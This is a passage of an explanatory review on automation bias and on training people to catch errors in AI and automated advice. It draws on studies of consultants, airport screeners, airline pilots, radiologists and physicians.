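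The sessions were short and the task was simple. The main outcome in the first experiment was errors on samples the AI got wrong, which doesn't show whether warned people also rejected more correct recommendations. Giving a warning takes almost no effort, so it is probably worth doing anyway, even for people who also take a longer course, such as AI literacy training for physicians.

### Training people to use the AI

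Training that mainly teaches people to get more out of an assistant may leave them worse at noticing when it is wrong. The best-known example comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, an experiment by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Some worked without AI, some used GPT-4, and some used GPT-4 after a short overview of *prompt engineering*, which means writing effective instructions for a language model.

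On tasks that suited GPT-4, such as developing ideas for a new product, consultants with access to it finished about 12% more tasks, worked about 25% faster and produced better work. The researchers also designed a business problem that GPT-4 was likely to get wrong. It required combining spreadsheet figures with information from interviews. Business Data Solutions' *Dell'Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), a summary of the experiment, gives the share of correct answers as 84.5% for consultants without AI, 70.6% for those with AI only, and 60.0% for those with AI who had also received the overview.

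The harm from having the AI is much clearer than the harm from the overview. If the consultants were divided evenly between tasks and conditions, each group had about 126 people, and a 10.6-point gap between the two AI groups would arise by chance about 8% of the time. The overview may have made people overconfident in the tool or encouraged them to hand over more of the problem, but these explanations are speculative.

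Even if the gap is real, it isn't evidence against training people to catch errors, because prompt engineering is a different skill. But an employer could easily confuse the two. A course that makes staff faster and happier with an assistant will look like a success on most days, and the employer would discover that staff had become less critical only by testing them with wrong outputs.

### Retraining with frequent targets

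Research on visual search has tested more concentrated practice with failures. In 2007, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had participants search simulated luggage for weapons that were usually rare. Several attempts to make participants less reluctant to report a weapon failed. The researchers succeeded when they interrupted the search with short bursts in which weapons were common and participants received feedback on every answer. Participants then kept a more suitable threshold for reporting a weapon when weapons became rare again and the feedback stopped.

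The timing of the feedback probably matters. When targets, such as weapons in bags, are rare, someone who is told about every mistake may hear mostly about false alarms, and will learn to object less. During a short period when half the bags contain a weapon, they hear about many more misses. If the feedback then stops, nothing immediately teaches them to go back to objecting less.

Wolfe and colleagues later tried this with 125 newly trained airport screeners in the United States. The screeners searched three blocks of simulated bags in which at most 5% contained a threat, then a block with feedback in which half did, and then another block with few threats. They did better in the last block than in the first three and were more willing to report a threat. Everyone completed the blocks in the same order, so ordinary practice may explain some of the improvement. The last block also came straight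 after the block with feedback, so the result doesn't show how often screeners would need retraining at work.

In these experiments, rarity mainly changed people's criterion for reporting a weapon. Retraining moved the criterion back but did not clearly make people better at recognising a weapon. Cox notes that rarity typically reduces both correct detections and false alarms, so reversing this effect should increase both.

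### Planted threats at airports

Airports also use seeded errors during real work. In *threat image projection*, software adds an image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. Screeners who report the threat see a message that it was artificial, and those who let the bag through see a message that they missed it. Screeners therefore see threats far more often than passengers carry them, and get feedback they would almost never get from real threats.

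The system also gives supervisors each screener's detection rate, but they need the false alarm rate as well, since a screener who stopped every bag would score 100%.

The detection rate also covers only the threats in the image library. Screeners may learn to recognise particular images, or the slightly unnatural look of an object that software has pasted into a bag, and a smuggler's weapon would give them neither clue. The same concern applies to errors that a trainer plants in AI output, particularly if the trainer writes them by hand and the assistant's own errors are subtler.

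Suppose, using invented figures, that reviewers catch 50% of an assistant's errors, and that practice with planted errors raises this to 80% for errors that resemble the planted ones. Detection of other errors might stay at 50%, or it might fall to 30% because reviewers now focus on the kinds of error they practised on.

| Real errors per thousand outputs | Missed before practice | Missed after, if detection of other errors stays at 50% | Missed after, if it falls to 30% |
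|---|---|---|---|
| 8 like the planted ones, 2 others | 5 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| 2 like the planted ones, 8 others | 5 | 4.4 | 6.0 |

In the bottom right cell, practice has made things worse. Yet a test that used more errors like the planted ones would show detection rising from 50% to 80% in all four cases. A fairer test would use errors the assistant actually made, ideally ones uncovered by a later investigation, and would keep some kinds of error out of the practice sessions. The Berlin results are a reason to take the problem seriously, because practice with one kind of failure didn't help with the other, even though the missed alarm and the wrong diagnosis came from the same aid.

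### Whether planted errors cause false alarms

Planted errors also make errors seem more common than they are. In the earlier audit example, they raised the share of wrong outputs that reviewers saw from 1% to about 6%. The reviewer from the earlier examples, who has a d′ of 2 and for whom a miss is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, might then adopt the criterion that would be best if the assistant were wrong 6% of the time.

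| Per thousand real outputs, 10 of them wrong | Criterion for 1% errors | Criterion for 6% errors |
|---|---|---|
| Errors missed | 4 | 1 |
| Correct outputs rejected | 36 | 188 |

The reviewer catches about 3 more real errors but rejects about 150 more correct outputs, or roughly 50 for each extra error caught. That is worthwhile only if a miss is more than about 50 times as harmful as a false alarm. It probably is worthwhile when looking for a bomb in a suitcase, where a false alarm means a few minutes of searching, but probably not when looking for a small mistake in an internal report.

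The Berlin experiments can't show whether failure training makes people reject more correct diagnoses, because they counted the wrong diagnoses that people accepted but not the correct ones they rejected. The effect was probably small there, since a participant who became suspicious could open a few readings and see whether AFIRA was right. A lawyer or programmer often has no such quick way to check, and might simply reject more of the assistant's work after experiencing practice failures.

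## Training pilots to monitor cockpit automation

Airline pilots can often check their automation quickly, because several cockpit instruments show related facts about the flight. They also train regularly in simulators, and researchers have studied their errors with automation for decades. Aviation therefore probably has the longest record of training people not to rely too much on automation. But few of the studies compare one kind of training with another.

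### What the two pilots watch

On a modern airliner, an autopilot can steer for most of the flight while the pilots choose its settings and monitor the *flightpath*. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) defines the flightpath as the aircraft's trajectory and energy (speed, height and thrust). The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) advises pilots to keep comparing what they expect the aircraft to do with what the instruments show. They should also check which mode the autopilot is in, such as holding an altitude or descending at a fixed rate, because an autopilot in the wrong mode can work as designed and still take the aircraft off its intended path.

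The *pilot flying* controls the flightpath, either by hand or through the autopilot. The *pilot monitoring* checks the flightpath and handles most other tasks, such as radio calls to the company. A pilot monitoring who notices a deviation should call it out, then suggest a correction and, if necessary, take the controls. In one FAA example, the pilot monitoring takes over after the pilot flying fails to respond to two callouts. Pilots therefore learn how to object as well as what to look for, which probably helps a junior pilot when the captain is making the mistake.

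Airlines used to call the second pilot the "pilot not flying". According to an FAA advisory committee, official guidance began to emphasise the term "pilot monitoring" in 2003, on the grounds that a job title should describe what someone does. The committee's leading examples of poor monitoring are the crashes of Colgan Air 3407 and Air France 447 in 2009 and Asiana 214 in 2013.

Concern about monitoring is older than those crashes. Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, cites a 1994 review by US accident investigators, who found inadequate monitoring or cross-checking in 31 of 37 major accidents that involved the flight crew. But Jarvis points out that investigators have no record of where the pilots were looking. They infer poor monitoring when the crew missed something, which doesn't show that a crew could realistically have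 done better.

Jarvis therefore tracked the eye movements of 17 Boeing 737 crews in a simulator as they approached London Heathrow. Each pilot took both roles, with and without the autopilot. The table covers 375 seconds of each flight and two displays, one for the aircraft's attitude (pitch and bank) and one for navigation.

| Average seconds spent looking | Flying by hand | Autopilot on |
|---|---|---|
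| Attitude display, pilot flying | 213 | 48 |
| Attitude display, pilot monitoring | 59 | 40 |
| Navigation display, pilot flying | 18 | 53 |
| Navigation display, pilot monitoring | 36 | 51 |

The pilot flying spent less than a quarter as much time looking at the attitude display with the autopilot on as with it off. The pilot monitoring also looked less at attitude and more at navigation. Two pilots who shift their attention in the same way are likely to miss the same things, so a second pilot may add less protection than an airline expects.

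The shift may be sensible, since the autopilot is controlling the aircraft's attitude, and Jarvis didn't test whether the shift made crews miss any failures. But it suggests that some official advice is unrealistic. Regulators have told pilots to monitor the instruments just as they would when flying by hand, which Jarvis doubts they can do. The FAA's 2022 guidance still includes this advice.

### Teaching people about automation bias

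Skitka's group tested whether a second person or better instructions would reduce automation errors. The experiment, which Skitka describes in the NASA report, used the same simulated-flight task as the comparison of students with and without an aid. Of the 144 students, 48 worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. Over four flights, the aid failed to announce 6 events and gave 6 wrong instructions.

In each pair, both students watched the display, but only the "pilot" steered and pressed the buttons. The "co-pilot" also had a sheet of 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

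All the students heard the same warning about the aid as in the earlier experiment. The experimenters told one group that they *could* check the aid's instructions and two other groups that they *must*. They also told one of these two groups that people tend to rely too much on such aids, and explained what omission and commission errors are and how to avoid them. Half of all the students saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid.

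| What the students heard | Wrong instructions followed, of 6 |
|---|---|
| You can check | 3.84 (64%) |
| You must check | 3.31 (55%) |
| You must check, plus an explanation of the errors | 2.59 (43%) |

Skitka reports that the explanation group made significantly fewer commission errors than either of the other groups. However, the reported test statistic is more than three times as large as the report's averages and standard deviations imply. When recalculated from those figures, the overall effect of training is still significant (p ≈ 0.03), and the explanation group still did better than the "can check" group, but its lead over the "must check" group is no longer significant. So the combination of explaining the errors and ordering people to check probably helped, but it is unclear how much each contributed.

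The training reduced commission errors, but none of the instructions significantly affected omission errors. On average, students missed 1.85 of the 6 unannounced events (31%). One published summary credits the training with reducing omission errors among students, but this is incorrect according to both the NASA report and the abstract of the journal version, by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick.

This pattern makes sense. A student who has learned to distrust instructions can check the gauge before pressing the button, but knowing about omission errors doesn't free up attention for scanning the map and gauges while steering. In the Berlin simulator, by contrast, practice with missed alarms reduced omission errors but not commission errors, so explanation and practice might work well together.

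The "Verify" prompt made no significant difference to either kind of error. It appeared beside every instruction, right or wrong, so it didn't help students tell which ones to check. Many AI products permanently display a similar notice that the assistant can make mistakes, and this result is a reason to expect little benefit from it.

Working in pairs didn't help significantly either. If each of two people misses 31% of the unannounced events, and they miss them independently, both will miss only about 10%. An improvement that large would very probably have been visible with 48 pairs and 48 solo students, but a small one could easily have gone unnoticed. The co-pilots also had arithmetic to do, which may have made them less useful, though real co-pilots have other work too.

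Skitka reports that automation bias also persisted among crews of professional pilots in a parallel NASA simulator study. That study had no pilots flying alone for comparison, so it can't show whether a second professional helps. The figures above all come from students who had only a few minutes of practice before the test.

### Holding pilots accountable

The students had little to lose by following a wrong instruction. If carelessness were the main problem, holding people accountable for their performance should help. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested this in *Automation bias* (1998) with pilots of aircraft that have computerised displays. The pilots flew simulated flights on which the automation sometimes failed, and the researchers varied how accountable the pilots were for their performance.

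Imposing accountability on pilots made no significant difference. In a further analysis, pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were significantly more likely to double-check it against other information, and they made fewer errors.

The study doesn't show that training pilots to feel accountable would improve their monitoring. Conscientious people may both feel more accountable and check more, even if the feeling itself has no effect. Pilots who knew they had checked carefully may also have been more willing to call themselves accountable afterwards. The study tested cause and effect only by imposing accountability, which didn't measurably help. Perhaps it added little because airline pilots already expect to answer for their mistakes, with their licences and sometimes their lives at stake. If so, imposing accountability might have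 more effect on people who currently face no consequences for approving bad work.

Mosier and colleagues also found that when pilots explained their decisions, they tended to remember cues that had not been there but that they would have expected to see, such as further signs of a problem the automation had reported. An instructor who relies on a pilot's own account of a simulator session may therefore hear about plausible checks that didn't inform the decision. A recording of the instruments is a much better basis for feedback. Likewise, a reviewer's honest statement that all the evidence supported the AI's answer isn't good evidence that it did.

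### Practising surprises

*Startle Effect Management* (Field, Boland and colleagues, 2018) says that commercial airline training has always included emergencies but may contain only limited surprise. A pilot who knows that an engine will fail on the next take-off can practise the response without having to work out what has gone wrong.

Researchers in the Netherlands tested whether this matters. They split 20 airline pilots into two groups of 10 and had them practise in a simulator that behaved like a light twin-engined aircraft, which handled differently from the jets they flew at work. Both groups flew 14 short runs with engine and rudder failures, for about half an hour in total. One group knew beforehand what would fail and repeated each type of failure several times before moving on. The other group knew only that something would fail, and the type, timing and side of the failure kept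 changing. After the first of every two runs, these pilots learned what the failure had been.

All 20 pilots then took two tests. In the first, the airspeed display gradually began to read too low, a fault that neither group had practised. In the second, the right engine slowly lost power on take-off, and the rudder later lost most of its effect. The pilots had practised these failures separately but had to work out for themselves how to land with both.

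| | Predictable practice | Varied practice |
|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Average throttle near the end of the flight (high is dangerous) | 56% | 19% |
| Seconds to identify the engine failure | 20.5 | 22.0 |
| Seconds to identify the rudder failure | 24.1 | 10.9 |
| Seconds to identify the false airspeed display | 136 | 118 |

The difference in landings is very large and unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few pilots (p ≈ 0.005 on an exact test). Four of the pilots with predictable practice lost control in the air. Three of them responded by adding power, which made the problem worse.

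None of the differences in identification time was statistically significant. Only 12 of the 20 pilots identified the rudder failure, so the gap in their times could easily be chance. Varied practice clearly helped pilots handle a problem that combined failures they knew, but there is no good evidence that it helped them notice one sooner. The false airspeed display is the test most like catching an AI's error, because the pilots had to realise that plausible-looking information was wrong. Varied practice helped little or not at all on that test.

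The pilots with varied practice took longer to identify failures during practice, so an instructor who judged the two courses by how smoothly practice went would probably have chosen the predictable one. The instructor wouldn't have noticed the mistake by asking the pilots, since both groups enjoyed the practice about equally. The tests followed soon after the practice, so the study doesn't show how long the benefit lasts.

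### What regulators require

The current binding US rule on monitoring, the FAA's *Pilot monitoring* (2024), is a single sentence. It requires any pilot who is at the controls but not flying to carry out the monitoring duties in the airline's manual. Other binding rules require airlines to train pilots in monitoring, managing automation, flying by hand and managing the aircraft's energy.

*Flightpath Management* gives detailed advice on meeting the rules, though airlines can meet them in other ways. It recommends training and testing crews on how to divide their attention, when to intervene, and which situations make monitoring likely to lapse. It also recommends that airlines look for procedures that interfere with monitoring. One airline stopped making passenger announcements whenever the aircraft climbed or descended through 10,000 feet, a step it had required, because the announcements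 distracted a pilot just when air traffic control was likely to issue new instructions.

The FAA also recommends *reasonableness checks*, in which pilots compare a computer's input or output with a rule of thumb or their own rough estimate to catch gross errors. These checks should be easy to do. If the two figures differ a lot and the crew has plenty of time, as at the gate, they can consult other sources. If time is short, as just before descent, they might switch to a simpler, more cautious plan.

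The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, is more explicit about overreliance. Its *Annex II to ED Decision 2015/022/R* (2015) says training should cover the limits of automation and of the people using it, with special attention to overreliance, complacency and a false sense of security. Simulator sessions on automation should include surprises caused by the system and by the pilots themselves. Pilots should also learn when to intervene and how to manage startle. Airlines should cover all the recurrent topics at least every three years. Like the FAA's advice, this text describes an accepted way of meeting the law and isn't the law itself. The UK regulator, the CAA, publishes a very similar version as *AMC1 ORO.FC.115 Crew resource management (CRM) training*.

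EASA advises against training crews of two or more with computer-based courses alone, and wants instructors to assess crews on observable behaviour. That is a higher standard than the slideshow and quiz many employers use to train staff on AI. But neither the FAA's guidance nor EASA's sets a minimum share of automation errors that a crew must catch, so an airline can follow both without finding out what share its own pilots catch.

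### What carries over to AI assistants

Other professions have begun to borrow from aviation. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* recommends that surgeons maintain and periodically test their ability to work without AI, as pilots do with manual flying, and treat AI as a tool that needs active supervision. It also cites pilots' reasonableness checks as a model. For example, a doctor could estimate a drug dose from the patient's weight before reading the AI's figure, which would catch a tenfold error but probably not a 20% one.

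The research on crews is relevant to any organisation that plans to add a second reviewer. Two programmers who read the same AI-written summary and the same highlighted lines may miss the same things, much as Jarvis's pilots did. Giving them different jobs would probably be better. One could read the code while the other writes tests from the original request, without seeing the AI's solution. No experiment described here has tested that arrangement, but it addresses the problem that Jarvis observed.

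Tool design matters as well as user training. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) draws lessons for AI from Airbus and Boeing aircraft and concludes that interfaces can contribute to automation bias even in highly trained pilots.

Pilots' biggest advantage over people who check AI output is that they can compare a reading with independent evidence. The pilots with the false airspeed display could check it against the aircraft's pitch, vertical speed and ground speed, and the feel of the controls, none of which depended on the faulty reading. Someone checking an AI's summary of a court judgment can compare it only with the judgment itself, and reading that may take nearly as long as writing the summary would have.

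Pilots also train mostly for known failures. Engines, rudders and airspeed displays fail in ways that engineers understand and can reproduce in a simulator. An aircraft type stays in service for decades, so lessons about its automation remain useful. A company, however, may replace its AI model several times a year, and each new model may make different mistakes. Practice for AI reviewers is much cheaper to set up because it needs only a collection of past outputs with known errors, not a full-motion simulator, but most of the expense would come from keeping that collection up to date.

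Reviewers of AI work have one advantage over pilots in that they can usually stop to investigate a problem. A crew that gets a fire warning has to keep flying the aircraft while deciding whether the warning is real. A programmer who is uneasy about a code change can leave it unmerged until the next day and ask whoever wrote the surrounding code.

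## Clinicians using diagnostic AI

Radiologists can also look at the image again before they decide, but wrong advice still changes their answers a great deal. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious each one looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI system that was in fact simulated. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

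| Radiologists' correct ratings | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were about equally accurate when the software's suggestions were correct, so a hospital that tested its staff only on such cases could hardly have told the beginners from the experts.

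Overall accuracy across the 40 test cases works out to roughly 62%, 64% and 71%. Accepting every suggestion would have scored 70%, so only the very experienced readers did better than the system, by about one percentage point. Inexperienced readers were the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which could lead to needless tests in a clinic.

Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of the clinical evidence, that a good deployed system would be wrong far less than 30% of the time. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to how many patients wrong advice harms. If the system had been wrong once in 100 cases and the readers had behaved the same way, its errors would have lowered even the inexperienced group's overall accuracy by less than one percentage point. However, people who meet fewer errors usually catch a smaller share of them, so readers in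 clinical practice might follow an even larger share of the wrong suggestions. But they might also take more care than the readers in the experiment, whose answers did not affect any patient's health.

Every reader received a suggestion for every image, so the experiment compares wrong advice with right advice but doesn't show how well the same readers would have done without advice.

### How much experience protects

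Experience gave much stronger protection in a more recent simulation. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents 15 written breast-imaging cases, each with an AI's estimate of cancer risk. For each case, half the residents saw a sensible estimate and half saw a deliberately wrong one.

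Junior residents, who were in their first three years, chose the right management 77.3% of the time when the AI's estimate was sensible and 45.3% when it was wrong. Senior residents, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, did so 90.7% and 89.3% of the time. The seniors' median confidence in the AI's estimate was 5 out of 5 when it was sensible and 1 when it was wrong, while the juniors' medians were 4 and 3. The seniors were evidently better at telling good estimates from bad ones, not just more suspicious of the AI.

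The wrong estimates were easy to spot, though. They differed from the sensible ones by at least 33 percentage points, and the residents read descriptions of the findings instead of interpreting images. There were only 10 residents in each group, and the seniors differed from the juniors in more than the rotation. The result provides some evidence for teaching people more breast radiology, but little evidence about courses on AI.

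Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, had nine radiologists read 20 brain scans with and without commercial software that marks possible aneurysms (bulges in an artery). The software marked some places where there was no aneurysm. When reading without the software, the three least experienced radiologists were certain that these places had no aneurysm in 19 of 30 readings. With the software, they were certain in only 7 of 30. The three most experienced radiologists were certain in 19 of 30 readings both with and without it.

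Two of the radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up a mark for legal reasons even if they doubted it. Better training in recognising false marks wouldn't change that decision, because they would already suspect the mark was wrong. They overrule the software less than they otherwise would because doing so could have worse consequences for them than an unnecessary scan.

Experience doesn't always protect people as well as it did in these two small studies. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a test with manipulated AI output in which the rate of automation bias was 41.7% among the least experienced readers and 30.0% among the most experienced.

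Readers can also miss a cancer because the software didn't mark it. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 mammography cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, readers' median sensitivity (the share they found) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* adds that readers were less likely to look at these cancers and looked at them for less time. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but the eye movements are good evidence that the lack of prompts affected where readers searched.

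A mistaken belief about the software may contribute to this. Many radiologists in the aneurysm study believed the makers had tuned the software to miss very little, and they showed little concern about aneurysms it might overlook. A short course could correct that belief if the hospital knew the software's real miss rate.

*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, describes research in which clinicians followed wrong advice about chest X-rays even after being told that the system was unreliable. Sánchez cites another experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much whether it supposedly came from an AI or a human expert. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to advice, which a course about AI might not address.

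### Twenty hours of AI literacy training

In the summer of 2025, Ihsan Qazi, Ayesha Ali and colleagues in Pakistan tested whether physicians with substantial AI training are still vulnerable to wrong advice (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). All 44 physicians in the trial had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

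The physicians had 75 minutes to work through six written cases, with ordinary reference materials and optional recommendations from ChatGPT. Half of them could see ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians who didn't know which group each answer came from scored the answers on the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

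| | Unaltered advice | Errors in 3 of 6 cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Accuracy of the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

The 14-point difference is an average over all six cases, so it understates the loss on the three altered ones. If the whole loss came from those three, scores on them fell by about 28 points. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. If the errors didn't affect participants who never consulted it, those who did lost roughly 40 points on the altered cases. These are rough estimates, but the effect was clearly large for people who had spent 20 hours learning about AI and were free to ignore the advice.

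The course didn't make physicians immune to the AI's errors, since those who had taken it still lost 14 points on average. The trial can't show whether or how much the course helped, because both groups had taken it. If untrained physicians would have lost 28 points on average under the same conditions, the training halved the loss. If they would have lost 14, it had no effect, and if they would have lost 10, it made things worse.

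To find out, researchers would need four groups: trained and untrained physicians, with and without errors in the advice. The effect of training on the damage would be

loss from wrong advice among untrained physicians − loss from wrong advice among trained physicians

They would also need to compare trained and untrained physicians on cases where the AI's advice was correct. Otherwise, a course that taught physicians to distrust all AI advice could look like a success.

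Sánchez, whose review covers research up to August 2026, describes this as the only randomised trial relevant to whether training protects physicians, and also notes the missing comparison. Vicente and Matute's experiments did include people who received no warning, but they tested brief messages given to lay people, which are very different from a 20-hour course for physicians.

The trial also had no group working without ChatGPT, so it doesn't show whether half-wrong advice was worse than none. LUMS, the university in Lahore where Qazi works, reports that in another trial by the group, 58 physicians took a 20-hour course that included recognising AI errors. Those who then used GPT-4o scored 71% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 43% for those who used conventional online resources.

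That result is far better than the one in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo et al., 2024), which did not test training. There, 50 physicians had median scores of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The Pakistani course may have contributed to the difference, but the trials also used different models, and the Pakistani physicians had much more room to improve. Without AI, they scored 43%, compared with 74% in the other trial.

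### Warnings that change from case to case

The same group then tried changing what physicians see beside the advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians trained in AI use six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Unlike in the earlier study, the recommendations for all participants included deliberate errors, in three of the six cases. Half the physicians also saw a two-part *nudge*, a prompt meant to influence a decision without restricting it.

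The first part gave ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests. The second was a coloured signal for each recommendation, based on confidence ratings from three language models. According to the trial's entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the signal was

- red if the models' average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy
- orange if it was higher than that but below 100%
- green if it was 100%, although the usual safety warnings stayed on the screen.

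Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This figure combines the cases with right and wrong advice, so it doesn't show how the nudge affected each. The nudge would produce about the same average if it raised scores by about 15 points on the wrong recommendations without changing them on the right ones, or if it raised them by 20 on the wrong ones and lowered them by 5 on the right ones. In the second scenario, part of the benefit would come from general suspicion, and the nudge would be much less useful with an assistant that is wrong only once in 100 cases.

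The coloured signal could plausibly improve discrimination because it varies with the case, unlike the "Verify" prompt in the simulated-flight experiments. But the trial tested it together with the accuracy figure, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

The signal may also work less well on an assistant's own mistakes. The researchers inserted these errors, so there was little reason for other language models to share them. Models trained on similar material may well make some of the same mistakes, and could then assign high confidence to a wrong answer. GPT-5.1, which supplied the recommendations, was also one of the three models that rated them.

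The nudge isn't training, either. Everyone in the trial had already taken a course (the registered plan required at least 10 hours), and nobody tested whether physicians caught more errors after the signal was removed. A hospital that relied on the nudge would have to keep running the signal and keep checking that red still indicated a likely error.

### Practising on wrong advice

Medical schools are beginning to let students experience how an AI influences their reasoning. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot exercise for second-year students. After a lecture on what AI can and can't do, the students ranked the possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot, and then ranked them again.

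Of 185 students, 65 became more accurate after using the chatbot and 26 became less accurate. Both groups reported being more influenced by the AI than students whose accuracy stayed the same. The students could apparently tell that the AI had changed their answers, but not whether the change was an improvement. Asking reviewers how much an assistant influenced them is therefore unlikely to reveal whether it misled them.

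The students who did worst at first improved most, but this is weaker evidence of a benefit for struggling students than it sounds. People who do badly on a first attempt tend to improve on a second anyway, and those who did well have less room to improve. The pilot also can't isolate the lecture's effect, because every student heard it. Its main result is the change in students' accuracy, not the share of planted errors they caught.

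Hayden and colleagues recommend combining such cases with a teacher-led discussion. That seems sensible, because the 26 students could learn from the discussion that the AI had misled them. Without it, they might finish the exercise feeling that the AI had helped.

Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, tested deliberately misleading AI in a randomised trial with 111 medical students. Misleading explanations lowered the students' accuracy, while correct ones were not significantly better than no explanations. The trial measured the students' vulnerability to misleading AI but did not test a course meant to reduce it.

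Several papers recommend training clinicians with planted errors. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* proposes simulations with intentionally wrong AI advice, along with an independent first assessment of the patient. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Education* proposes a simulator with built-in AI faults that learners must detect and correct. *Flight rules for clinical AI* recommends regular simulator sessions for clinicians and their AI systems, modelled on those for airline pilots. The best evidence for these proposals still comes from outside medicine.

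In the Berlin simulator, practice with missed alarms didn't help people catch wrong diagnoses, so radiologists probably need practice both with cancers the software fails to mark and with false marks. Training sessions should also include plenty of correct advice, and instructors should count how much of it learners reject. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes cases in which clinicians' trust collapsed after they saw an AI make errors, even though it was still performing within the expected range. A simulator session in which half the advice is wrong could cause the same loss of trust.

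According to RSNA, the radiology society whose journal published the mammography experiment, Dratsch has also suggested showing how probable each output is, teaching users how the system reasons, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. Accountability may not help much, since imposing it on airline pilots made no significant difference to their errors.

### Better results despite missed AI errors

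In the largest trial, AI improved screening, although these experiments might suggest it would make screening worse. MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned women in Sweden's national screening programme to either AI-supported reading or the usual reading by two radiologists. Sánchez summarises the trial's three main analyses, and the table uses those that cover the full trial.

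| | Standard double reading | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Cancers that surfaced between screenings, per 1,000 | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Sensitivity | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial had 105,934 participants, and radiologists' reading work fell by 44%. The rise in cancers found was statistically significant, but the fall in cancers diagnosed between screenings was not. The trial did show that AI-supported reading was not worse on the second measure by more than a set margin.

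Specificity was identical, with a false alarm rate of 1.5% in both groups, so the gain didn't come only from a greater readiness to call women back. These figures give a d′ for finding cancer of about 2.8 under standard reading and 3.0 with AI, which means the radiologists and the software together were somewhat better at telling cancers from healthy tissue. However, some of the extra cancers might never have harmed anyone, and the trial measured neither this overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

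MASAI measured the result of the whole process, not how often radiologists caught the software's mistakes. Its result is compatible with the eye-tracking study, because total detection can improve even when radiologists become much worse at finding the cancers the software misses. In a hypothetical set of 100 cancers, the software marks 90 and misses 10. If detection of the unmarked cancers drops from 71% to 39%, as in that study, radiologists find about 3 fewer of them. If the marks raise detection of the other 90 from 75% to 85%, radiologists find 9 more, for a net gain of about 6.

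In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatologists each answered 16 dermatology questions alone. For each question, they then saw an answer from an AI called CORA, with the sources it cited, and could change their answers. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

Chanda and colleagues' counts are detailed enough to separate the questions that CORA got right from those it got wrong.

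| Physicians' accuracy | CORA right (644 decisions) | CORA wrong (92 decisions) | All 736 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before seeing CORA's answer | 73% | 52% | 71% |
| After seeing it | 90% | 34% | 83% |

After seeing CORA's 92 wrong answers, physicians finished with the right answer only 34% of the time, compared with 52% when working alone. That is a poor result for error detection. But CORA was right seven times as often as it was wrong, so the improvement on its correct answers easily made up for the loss.

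Whether using an AI raises overall accuracy depends on whether

share of AI answers that are right × gain when it is right > share that are wrong × loss when it is wrong

Here physicians' accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points when CORA was right and fell by about 18 when it was wrong. If physicians always reacted like this, CORA would have to be wrong about 47% of the time before using it lowered their overall accuracy. In practice they would presumably notice that it was wrong so often and react differently.

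The physicians could also have done better. They would have been 87.5% accurate if they had accepted all of CORA's answers, and 94% accurate if they had accepted only the right ones and otherwise kept their own. So they had quite a lot to gain from getting better at telling CORA's right answers from its wrong ones, but a course that only made them more suspicious of it would probably have lowered their overall accuracy.

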